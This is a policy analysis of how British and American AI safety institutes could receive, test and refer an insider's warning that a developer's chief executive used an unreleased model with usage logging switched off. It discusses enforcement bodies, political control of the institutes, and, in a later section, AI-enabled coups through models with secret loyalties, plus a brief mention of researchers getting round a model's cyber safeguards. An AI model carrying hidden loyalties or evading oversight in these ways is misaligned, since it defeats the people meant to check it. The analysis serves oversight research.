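An accusation against a chief executive is different because outsiders cannot check it, and the accused could spend the 45 days deleting messages and looking for the source. If the accusation is false, publishing it would harm an innocent person and might lead to a libel suit. Even if it is true, the public could do little with the news that some logs were off for three weeks. The institute might also reach the deadline without knowing what the staff had used the model for, and would then have to publish anyway or break its own rule.

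A fixed deadline for the developer's answer makes sense. If the developer hasn't answered satisfactorily within seven days, the intake officer would have to take the next step, even if colleagues would rather wait. This rule would help the officer resist pressure to go easy on a developer whose next model AISI badly wants to test. It would also stop a company from delaying indefinitely by promising a fuller reply soon.

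### The first question

AISI's intake officer sends the first question 15 days before the test. It goes to the safety team of every company whose models AISI tests:

> We are asking all the developers we work with how they record internal use of their models. For each unreleased model your staff use, has any account ever been exempt from usage logging? If so, how many accounts were exempt, who approved the exemptions, and why? Please reply within seven days, and keep all records of internal use until we have finished testing.

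The opening sentence can call the question routine only if AISI has also sent it to other developers. Otherwise AISI would be lying to a company whose trust it needs, and its safety team could find out by calling another company's safety team.

The phrase "since internal use began" covers the three weeks without singling them out. The question refers to accounts, not to the chief executive's staff, the screenshots or the message. It requires a number, a name and a reason because a request to "describe your approach to logging" would probably get a paragraph copied from the company's published framework. Wang and colleagues similarly say that voluntary commitments should specify what evidence would show that a company has met them.

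Asking the company to keep its records could prompt a guilty executive to delete them. But without a request, the company might delete them routinely, and nobody could blame it. Deleting them after receiving a written request would look much worse in a later investigation.

The officer shows the London engineer the draft before sending it. She asks the officer to remove a request that the company also keep records of "changes to logging settings", because it comes too close to what her screenshots show. The letter may still worry the chief executive's staff, who know that their logs were off, no matter how many other companies receive it. The engineer accepts the risk that they will check who has opened the settings page.

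CAISI could send the same question, and the American law on false statements would give the company more reason to answer honestly. But two institutes asking about logging in the same week would look suspicious. The engineers know about both reports, but the institutes do not, so the San Francisco lawyer asks CAISI to wait.

The answer can change the officer's estimate of 10 per cent in the same way as a test result. Suppose that, among companies whose executives had misused a model with the logs off, 50 per cent would refuse to answer, 40 per cent would deny that any account was exempt, and 10 per cent would admit it and give a harmless reason. Among companies where the logs were off for an innocent reason, suppose that 30 per cent would refuse, 4 per cent would deny it because the safety team didn't know, and 66 per cent would admit it and explain. These figures are invented, but they show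 how differently the three answers should affect the officer's estimate:

| Answer | Probability of misuse afterwards |
|---|---|
| Refusal | About 16% |
| Denial that any account was exempt | About 53% |
| Admission with a harmless reason | About 2% |

A refusal to answer is weak evidence of wrongdoing because innocent companies often refuse too. A harmless explanation should reassure the officer only if guilty executives seldom think to give one, and a clever guilty chief executive would make sure AISI received one. The officer should therefore ask for supporting evidence, such as a dated approval from the company's lawyers.

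The developer's safety team replies six days later, nine days before the test, that no account has been exempt from logging. If the screenshots are genuine, this is false, but the officer cannot tell whether the team is lying or doesn't know. The officer also cannot point out the contradiction without revealing that AISI has seen the settings page.

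## Passing the warning to a body that can act

The developer's denial contradicts the screenshots, and AISI's intake officer cannot demand the records that would show which is right. The officer can still make a referral, which means passing the warning and the institute's assessment to a body that can act on it. Britain and the United States each have several such bodies, but each body enforces only certain laws, and legislators wrote very few of those laws with a chief executive's secret use of an AI model in mind.

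### How Amazon's warning took two models off the market

In June 2026 Amazon told the US government about a weakness in one of Anthropic's models. About a day later Anthropic had to withdraw that model and a related one.

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, but Amazon's researchers found a way round them and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was already worried about what hackers could do to the financial system with Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, and added that other companies' models also concerned him.

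On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Anthropic replied that the technique was simple and that people could get the same results from other models. At 5:21 that afternoon it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

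Lutnick signed the letter, but other officials shaped the decision, and some had wanted to act even before Amazon's warning. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the adviser David Sacks. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, add that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had also damaged officials' trust by adding about 50 organisations to the 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern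 might obtain the models.

Accounts of CAISI's role differ. Transformer calls it peripheral. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control office, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler pointed to CAISI when asked whether his office had done the analysis. Both accounts could be true if CAISI supplied an assessment but had no say in how its superiors used it. But the letter arrived so soon after Jassy's call that the call very probably determined at least the timing.

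Getting the models back took 18 days. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, while CAISI's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings there, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

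Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw, and Anthropic found that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the weakness, but its comparison with other models is specific enough for outsiders to check. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export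 controls on latest AI models*).

Amazon's warning was effective because Jassy could reach a cabinet member within a day, the officials were already worried, and Lutnick could act by private letter without approval from other departments. Unlike an engineer, the head of an institute might have the same kind of access.

Amazon's case is only partly comparable to an insider's. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and nobody could fire it for speaking up. Its warning also concerned safeguards on a public product, which officials could test for themselves, whereas they cannot reproduce three weeks of unlogged use. The June order would not have stopped such use either, because it restricted only foreign nationals. Anthropic's American employees could still lawfully use both models inside the company, and so could an American chief executive.

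### Who could demand the records

The two engineers know that somebody turned off the logs for the chief executive's staff, although the company had promised to log internal use. The table rates each body against these facts.

| Body | Legal basis | What it needs in order to act | Fit with the running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (US) | Export-control law | A risk that the model will reach foreign military intelligence | Poor |
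| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Ban on unfair or deceptive business practices | Reason to look into possible harm to consumers | Fair, because of the broken promise |
| Justice Department and FBI (US) | Federal crimes such as fraud and hacking | An allegation to begin, probable cause to search | Unclear until someone learns what the staff did |
| Congressional committees (US) | Power to investigate for the purpose of making laws | A willing chair or majority | Good on paper |
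| California's Attorney General | SB 53, the state's frontier AI law | A suspected breach of the published framework | Good |
| Police and National Crime Agency (UK) | Crimes such as fraud and computer misuse | For a search warrant, reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a serious enough offence | Unclear until someone learns what the staff did |
| Insolvency Service, for the Business Secretary (UK) | Companies Act 1985 | Good reason to suspect company misconduct | Fair |
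| Information Commissioner (UK) | Data protection law | A question about how a company uses personal data | Good only if the staff used personal data |
| Competition and Markets Authority (UK) | Competition and consumer law | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach | Poor |
| Ministers (UK) | National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Reasonable suspicion that a change of control threatens national security | Poor |

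### The American bodies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler runs, can act on a risk quickly because it does not have to prove that anyone broke the law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the June letter. One lets BIS impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries.

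BIS often sends companies private letters like this about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. BIS had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". BIS might stretch its powers again if a foreign government could steal a model, but it would have much less reason to do so if the problem were that some American executives had turned off their logs.

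The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can demand the kind of records that AISI can only request. It began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in summer 2026. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. It wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other, unnamed AI companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand.

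Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission compel companies to provide information for a study, even when it doesn't suspect a violation. In 2024 the FTC announced that it had sent such orders to Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies to study their investments and partnerships.

A referral to the FTC would rest on the developer's public promise to log internal use. The commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. But a promise has to matter to consumers, and a company could argue that nobody chose its chatbot because of how it logs its executives' use. Still, the FTC could ask about exempt accounts less conspicuously than AISI could, because one question in a 50-page demand would hardly suggest that there was an informant. If the developer were one of the companies already under investigation, the commission could add the question to a later demand.

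A private testing group that holds an insider's letter may have to hand it over to the FTC. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that the commission planned to request information from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

The Justice Department and the FBI have the strongest powers, but they can use them only to investigate a suspected federal crime. A grand jury can subpoena company records on suspicion alone, while a search requires a judge to find probable cause. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that using a computer system with permission is not hacking just because the purpose is bad. The chief executive's staff presumably had permission to use the model. Federal fraud law mostly requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so secretly using the model to keep a job is probably not fraud. Using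 it to break into a rival's network would clearly be a crime.

A criminal investigation would at least help preserve evidence. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, a person who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not yet begun. That penalty is a better deterrent than AISI's non-binding request to keep records.

A congressional committee can subpoena documents on almost any subject Congress could legislate on, so it could investigate misuse that broke no law. The chair or a majority of the committee usually has to agree to the subpoena. Other members can only write letters, as four House members from both parties did on 18 June, when they sent Lutnick 12 questions about the Anthropic order (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Sharing a secret with a committee is also risky,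 because the Constitution protects members from being sued over what they reveal in debate.

California's Attorney General is probably the best body to receive the warning in the running case. Only that office can enforce SB 53's rules for developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids a large developer from making a materially false statement about whether it is following its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The safety team's denial to AISI could therefore be a second violation. A frontier developer could easily pay a million dollars, but the Attorney General's investigators could also demand the records that show who changed the setting.

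### The British bodies

British investigators would first have to show a connection with Britain. One of the engineers works in London, but the chief executive, the staff and the records may all be in California.

The National Crime Agency (NCA) deals with serious and organised crime, including major cyberattacks, and local police forces deal with most other offences. Under the Fraud Act 2006, it is a crime for someone in a position of trust over another's finances to dishonestly abuse that position to make a gain or cause a loss. This offence fits an executive better than American fraud law does. Running a frontier model for three weeks uses expensive computing that the company paid for. The police would still have to show dishonesty, which is hard if the chief executive believed the work was for the company.

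The London engineer can already report to the Insolvency Service. Its investigators can require companies, including foreign ones that do business in Britain, to produce documents. They can later ask a court to disqualify a director or, in serious cases, wind up the company. They do not need to prove a crime first, so the Service is probably the best British recipient on the present evidence.

The Information Commissioner can demand information, order a company to stop using personal data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commissioner could use these powers against some conduct that no criminal law covers. If the staff used the model to profile British board members from their private messages, the Commissioner could order the company to stop, even if the plan was only to win a boardroom vote.

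The Competition and Markets Authority takes reports about harm to consumers and competition, according to the government's *Whistleblowing* list. It would have a case if the staff had used the model to fix prices with a rival, but nothing in the screenshots suggests they did.

Under the National Security and Investment Act, ministers can examine, block or unwind deals that give someone control over sensitive companies or assets. Assets include software and algorithms, so a model can count. A chief executive who only uses the company's model acquires no new right to it. But if the chief executive got the company to license an unfiltered copy to a private firm, ministers could demand information about the deal and perhaps reverse it.

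The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The centre cannot compel a developer, but its specialists could help police interpret computing records or trace an attack. Transformer reports that AISI already works with the centre and that a former GCHQ chief AI officer became AISI's interim director in September 2025.

### Misuse that breaks no law these bodies enforce

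These enforcers would have no case against some of the most worrying conduct. No general law in either country stops executives from keeping an unfiltered copy of their own model, leaving the board uninformed about it, or training an in-house model to put the chief executive first. The FTC could call it deceptive to sell such a model to customers as impartial, but that would not cover a model that only employees use.

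Using a model to plan a persuasion campaign, such as one to make the chief executive impossible to remove, is also mostly lawful. People have always made such plans with human advisers, but a much more capable model might make them far more effective.

If the chief executive breached a director's duties, the right to sue would belong mainly to the company or its shareholders, which is little help if the chief executive controls both. The remaining recipients are the board and elected politicians. A House of Commons committee can summon witnesses but has no reliable way to punish those who refuse. In 2019 the Commons found Dominic Cummings, a political adviser, in contempt for refusing to appear before a committee, but only admonished him.

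By the time a plan involves hacking, fraud or violence, it may be too advanced for a slow investigation to stop. An institute could warn an enforcer earlier, but it would be asking the enforcer to investigate conduct that is still legal.

### What an institute may pass on

An institute can share what an informant sent it more freely than what the company supplied. The engineers' screenshots did not come through the testing agreements, so confidentiality clauses in those agreements probably do not cover them. Those clauses are more likely to cover test results and the safety team's written denial. CAISI's agreements let evaluators from across government take part in testing, which suggests that CAISI can share results with other agencies. It is less clear that a developer agreed to let prosecutors use those results.

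The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. A convicted official loses the job and can be imprisoned for up to a year. Sharing the information with an agency that needs it for its legal duties will usually be lawful, but a careful official would ask a government lawyer first. The lawyer should be able to review two screenshots of a settings page in an hour, but reviewing training data that might reveal a secret loyalty could take weeks.

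British law makes some referrals easier than others. Section 7 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 lets anyone give the NCA information for its work without breaching a duty of confidence. The Data Protection Act 2018 has a similar rule for information that the Information Commissioner needs. For other recipients, AISI may have to argue that the public interest justifies breaking a confidence, and it would want legal advice first.

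No law in either country appears to require an institute to tell an informant about a referral. AISI still needs the London engineer's consent, because it accepted her condition that it would not share her report. The one reasonable exception is an immediate danger to life, and the intake officer should explain this before accepting any evidence.

In Britain, the engineer may be better off writing directly to the enforcer. Her legal protection depends on whom she told, and AISI forwarding her letter does not make it a report to a prescribed person. AISI can send its technical assessment separately, with a reference number so investigators can match it to her report.

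### What a useful referral contains

The official who opens a referral may never have heard of a usage log, so AISI should begin with two or three plain sentences stating the suspected breach and the law it falls under. An investigator can look into a claim such as "The company promised to log internal use and appears to have exempted the chief executive's staff", but not a long account of the risks of advanced AI.

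The officer should then separate what the engineer saw from what AISI has concluded. AISI should also list the innocent explanations, such as a confidential merger. An investigator who later discovers one that AISI left out will distrust the rest of the referral.

AISI can help most by telling investigators which records to demand. Without this help, investigators might ask for all "relevant documents" and receive a million pages. Someone who understands the systems would ask for the history of changes to the logging setting, the computing power each account used, and the approvals for both. AISI should also say how soon the company might delete these records and offer a specialist to help read them.

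The officer's 53 per cent estimate rests on guesses, so it would be more honest to write that misuse is "about as likely as not" and explain why. The referral should also state which details could identify the source and ask the recipient to call before using them.

### Sharing between AISI and CAISI

AISI and CAISI share research and model testing under a memorandum of understanding, according to Transformer. An accusation against a chief executive fits neither category, but the memorandum might still give officials a familiar route for passing on a warning. Each institute should therefore decide beforehand whether insiders' reports may go through it.

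Sharing could help when the evidence is in one country and the power to act is in the other. That is true in the running case, where the clearest violation is of California's law and AISI holds the false denial. AISI could also warn CAISI that the model due for testing might not be the one the chief executive's staff use.

Sharing the warning with CAISI is risky because AISI's promises do not bind American officials. Once CAISI has the London engineer's letter, the US Freedom of Information Act applies to that copy, and American officials decide who else in their government sees it. The White House might tell the company if it favours the developer, or use an unproven accusation as a pretext for acting against it if it does not. Sending a warning from CAISI to AISI carries the same risk, and CAISI would also have to check that American secrecy law let it send a company's information abroad.

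Intelligence services agree that the recipient will not pass material on without the sender's consent. The institutes could adopt the same rule, although a court or a determined minister might override it. A safer first step would be to ask a technical question without naming the developer or mentioning an informant. For example, AISI could ask how CAISI verifies that companies log internal use. If CAISI answers that it has a concern of its own, both institutes can ask their sources before saying more.

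Each institute should also ask its source who else has the evidence and whether anyone else has sent it, to avoid counting the same screenshots twice.

### The two referrals

Eight days before the test, AISI's officer tells the London engineer that the company has denied exempting any account. The engineer now agrees to a referral to the Insolvency Service, but not to the police or CAISI. She sends the Service the screenshots and the message herself and mentions that another person has copies. The officer sends it AISI's assessment the same afternoon, with a list of records to demand. The assessment describes the denial only in general terms, because AISI's lawyers are still checking whether the testing agreement lets them share the company's exact words.

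The San Francisco engineer's lawyer reports the suspected breach of SB 53 to California's Attorney General. The lawyer also agrees that CAISI may refer the matter to the FTC, as long as the FTC asks about logging only as part of a broader demand. CAISI's officer drafts the referral in a day. It then needs approval from the Commerce Department's lawyers, who work for Lutnick.

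## Who controls the institutes, and whether they would act on the warning

CAISI's draft referral is with lawyers who work for Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, and Lutnick works for the president. AISI's staff answer to British ministers. No statute guarantees either institute's independence, so a politician could tell either one to drop a warning or act on it faster. Most of the public evidence about how much politicians get involved comes from CAISI in 2026.

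### CAISI's leadership and reporting line

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, and replaced him within days. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, and that people attributed this partly to its dislike of Anthropic. But *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose someone else.

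Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after three months. According to Quartz (2026), the Commerce Department gave no reason and promised to announce a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only on 3 June, took over as acting head of CAISI. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader.

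This turnover could put an informant's confidentiality at risk. The San Francisco engineer has a written promise of confidentiality from an intake officer, but a new head of CAISI might want to read every open file. An acting head who also runs NIST may have little time to defend that officer against pressure from above.

The White House has also become more involved in CAISI's daily work. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had helped halt CAISI's public reports. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage CAISI. An unnamed White House official said the move was needed because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

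In November two former government officials told the Associated Press (AP) that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI, according to the version of the story ABC News carried.

None of these reports describes the White House changing a test result or suppressing a warning. The critics in the November story worry that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. A serious warning sent to CAISI would probably now reach the White House quickly, perhaps before a lawyer had checked who was allowed to see it. An informal reporting line also tends to leave fewer records of who told whom.

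### The Super Intelligence Force and the safety pact

On 4 October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on artificial intelligence, which he wants officials to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its other members include FTC chair Andrew Ferguson and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

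The Force does not appear to have a channel for insiders. ANI's *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026) quotes Trump's list of the groups the Force will deal with: consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Developers' employees could write to it anyway, but its first stated task is to keep America in the lead, so a warning that might stop a leading developer's work would be awkward for it.

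Ferguson's membership affects the running case because CAISI wants to refer the warning to the FTC. The commission is formally independent of the White House, but Trump dismissed both of its Democratic members in March 2025, and its chairman now also serves on a group that reports to the president. The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but it could still go easy on a company that the president wants to protect.

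On 29 September, a few days before the Force, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary safety pact called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The pact says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Trump suggested that about ten people might oversee the arrangement.

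Trump called the pact "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found that the White House had announced no way to enforce the pact. By November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

Published descriptions of the pact mention no channel for insiders either. An engineer's best route might be the outside auditor, who could take a warning to the board committee without going through the chief executive. Whether auditors may speak to employees in private will depend on contracts that the companies negotiate. The promised controls are also meant to monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking, so an auditor who followed the text closely might never ask how executives were using a model that worked as intended. Most of the people who signed for the companies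 were chief executives, so if one of them is misusing a model, the pact depends on that executive's good faith.

### AISI's ties to Downing Street, intelligence and industry

British ministers have less control over who works at AISI. They set its priorities and budget, but they do not normally hire or dismiss civil servants, so a minister would find it harder to replace a director within days. The Civil Service Code requires officials to be honest and politically impartial. If a minister's adviser told AISI's intake officer to discard a file, the officer could complain to the Civil Service Commission, which can investigate and recommend a remedy but cannot impose one.

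AISI has close informal ties to the prime minister's office and GCHQ. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who used to lead a team at OpenAI, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, Transformer reports, and the interim director appointed in 2025 came from GCHQ. These links probably help AISI get dangerous findings to people who can use them. They also mean that one person could learn of an accusation against a company as a tester and also advise the prime minister about that company.

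The government wants more from developers than safety. In July 2025 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered public services and investment in computing as well as research with AISI. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic that October. None of this is improper in itself, and no public evidence suggests that a minister has interfered with an AISI finding. But a minister about to announce a developer's new British data centre would have reason to hope that a warning about that company's chief executive was wrong.

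### How a warning could go wrong

Officials who favour the accused company could stall a warning by asking for another legal review, or dismiss it by deciding that two screenshots were too little evidence to justify upsetting a partner. To outsiders, either would look like ordinary caution, so the favouritism would be hard to prove, and the officials could easily believe they were just being cautious. No reported case shows CAISI or AISI treating an insider's warning this way, though neither is known to have received one.

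A government could also use a weak warning against a company it dislikes. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", according to Mitchell. The export controls that took its models off the market followed in June, based on evidence that Anthropic disputed. The government may have been right about the risk. But if the two engineers worked for a company in that position, an official might present their screenshots as proof of a plot, though the screenshots show only that somebody turned off a setting. Their employer could suffer badly even if the explanation turned out to be a merger.

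The engineers can't reliably predict which danger they face, because a company's standing with the government changes quickly. Anthropic lost its models to a government order in June and got them back within weeks. In September, its chief executive signed the pact at the White House. Different parts of the government also disagree, and the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model while the Pentagon treated the company as a risk.

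The worst outcome would be for the warning to reach an official who is involved in the misuse. That official would learn what the witnesses know and could tell the company which records to delete.

Something similar happened in 2019, when an American intelligence officer became worried that President Trump was pressing Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The officer first raised this through the CIA's chief lawyer, who contacted lawyers at the White House. The officer then made a formal complaint to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. Atkinson found it credible and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, who was supposed to give it to Congress within seven days. The acting director consulted the White House and the Justice Department and withheld it. Congress got the complaint weeks later, largely because Atkinson had told its intelligence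 committees that it existed. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

The complaint reached Congress because a statute had created the inspector general's office and a procedure for sending complaints from it to Congress. No statute requires CAISI to tell Congress when it receives an insider's warning. Its intake officer could go to the Commerce Department's inspector general, but presidents can remove inspectors general too, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in his first week back in office in 2025.

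### Collusion between developers and heads of government

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why someone in government might join in a developer's misuse. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and coups often fail because enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group could seize power without them.

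Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would make a coup easier. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that the army or the civil service then adopts. And a few people could get sole use of AI that is unmatched at tasks such as hacking or strategic planning. They consider company executives, heads of government and military officers as possible plotters.

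A head of government commands the armed forces and can appoint prosecutors, but lacks the best models and the people who know how to train them. A developer's chief executive has those, but has no lawful authority over anyone outside the company. A model secretly loyal to both could enter government offices through an ordinary purchase. The two could also protect each other, since the official could discourage investigations and the company could keep the official's requests out of its logs.

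This argument depends on AI that can replace large numbers of capable and trusted people, and it establishes that collusion is possible, not that it is likely. Chief executives and politicians also have good reasons to distrust each other, and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is evidence against a general alliance between them. A White House lunch doesn't show that they are conspiring, and governments have to work with developers, often in secret, to defend their countries.

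Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments check each other, and that information about powerful models go to several bodies with different interests. This way, oversight does not rely on finding one trustworthy overseer. For an insider, whether the recipient of a warning and the accused answer to the same person therefore matters more than the personal integrity of an institute's staff.

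### The case for being close to power

ABC News reports that some people welcome CAISI's new closeness to the White House because it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI's earlier distance gave it little independence that would have helped an informant. It was a small office in a laboratory within a department, and the White House could still choose its leader and suppress its reports. It then had little say in the decision to withdraw Anthropic's models.

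Access to senior officials also gets results. Amazon's chief executive spoke to Bessent and got action against those models. Axios reports that Wiles was receptive to Bessent's worries about Mythos and helped to reopen communication with Anthropic. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access to the models. If a CAISI official worked down the corridor from Wiles, a warning might be read the same day.

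This reply is persuasive for warnings about a dangerous capability or poor security, because officials usually have no personal stake in ignoring them and can ask someone to repeat the test. It is much less persuasive for warnings about misuse by leadership, because there is less evidence, the accused may be a donor or an ally, and the informant needs secrecy more than speed. An insider with a capability or security warning should probably be glad that CAISI has the White House's attention, but one with a warning about leadership should probably start elsewhere.

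### If the hidden work serves a senior official

In a version of the running case with one fact changed, the chief executive's staff spent the three weeks working for a senior White House official who wanted to know which civil servants would refuse an unlawful order and how to replace them. The engineers still have two screenshots and a message, and they cannot tell that the staff were working for the official.

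The developer can now correct its earlier denial and credibly explain that a government customer asked for secrecy, since such customers would also ask for it in lawful classified work. Earlier, an admission with a harmless reason would have lowered AISI's estimate from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If half of guilty executives had such a reason ready, the estimate would fall only to about 8 per cent.

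| Earlier step | Does it still help? |
|---|---|
| CAISI's written promise of confidentiality | Not much. The officer's superiors can ask for the file |
| The lawyer withholding the engineer's name | Yes. CAISI cannot pass on a name it does not have |
| Referral to the FTC | Doubtful. Its chairman also serves on a group that answers to the president |
| Federal laws against lying to officials and destroying records | Not much. The Justice Department chooses whom to prosecute, and the president can pardon |
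| Report to California's Attorney General | Yes, although federal officials may say that the records are classified |
| Report to a congressional committee | Yes, if its chair is willing to confront the White House |
| Reports to an MP and the Insolvency Service | Yes, although British ministers may not want a quarrel with Washington |
| AISI sharing the warning with CAISI | No. It could now tell the suspect |

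California's Attorney General becomes more useful in this version, because the president cannot dismiss an official elected by state voters. That may not last. Axios reports that Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council has been pushing for federal law to override state AI laws. The London engineer's refusal to let AISI share her report with CAISI now protects both engineers, though it looked overcautious earlier.

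Sending the warning to more people helps only if they are independent. Suppose, as an invented example, that each recipient has a 40 per cent chance of acting on the warning and a 10 per cent chance of telling someone involved. With three independent recipients, the chance that at least one acts rises to about 78 per cent, and the chance of at least one leak rises to about 27 per cent. If all three take instructions from the same official, they will tend to act or do nothing together, and the extra letters add little. CAISI, the FTC and the Super Intelligence Force are much closer to that situation than CAISI, California and a British MP are.

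If the official worked in Downing Street instead, warning AISI would be riskier than warning CAISI. The London engineer could still go to an opposition MP, but the Insolvency Service answers to a minister who sits in cabinet with the prime minister.

Three days before the test, CAISI's referral is still with the Commerce Department's lawyers. They have asked only whether the FTC needs to know which company it is. CAISI's officer cannot tell whether the lawyers are being careful or somebody has told them to wait.

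## Which added powers would make an institute a better recipient

Some of the changes that would have helped the two engineers need only a minister's signature or a page on a website. Others need a new law, and neither Parliament nor Congress seems close to passing an adequate one.

### Changes that need no new law

British ministers could make AISI a prescribed person by order, as they did for several other bodies in June 2026. If AISI had already been one, the London engineer could have written to it first and kept the stronger legal protection, instead of writing to her MP and waiting two weeks. AISI would then have had 30 days before the test instead of 16.

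The order would have to describe AISI's subject broadly. If it covered only threats to national security from AI, the engineer would need good reason to think that three weeks of missing logs fell within that description, when the staff might only have been planning a merger. A description such as "the development, testing and internal use of frontier AI models" would fit what she saw. But AISI would have no more power over the developer than it has now, and would probably have received the same false answer, only two weeks earlier.

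The United States has no such list. Congress could create the nearest equivalent by naming CAISI as a recipient in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so that an employee would not have to argue that CAISI counts as a regulator.

Either institute could also publish an intake policy this week. With one in place, the London engineer would not have had to write to a general address, and she would have known from the start that AISI would ask for her consent before any referral. CAISI's policy would be less dependable for an informant, because CAISI has had no permanent leader since July and a new leader could withdraw the policy.

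### A duty to answer

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send a monthly update to any employee who uses their internal reporting channel, as *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, explains. The update must describe the state of the company's investigation and what it has done. No similar rule requires a company to answer an institute.

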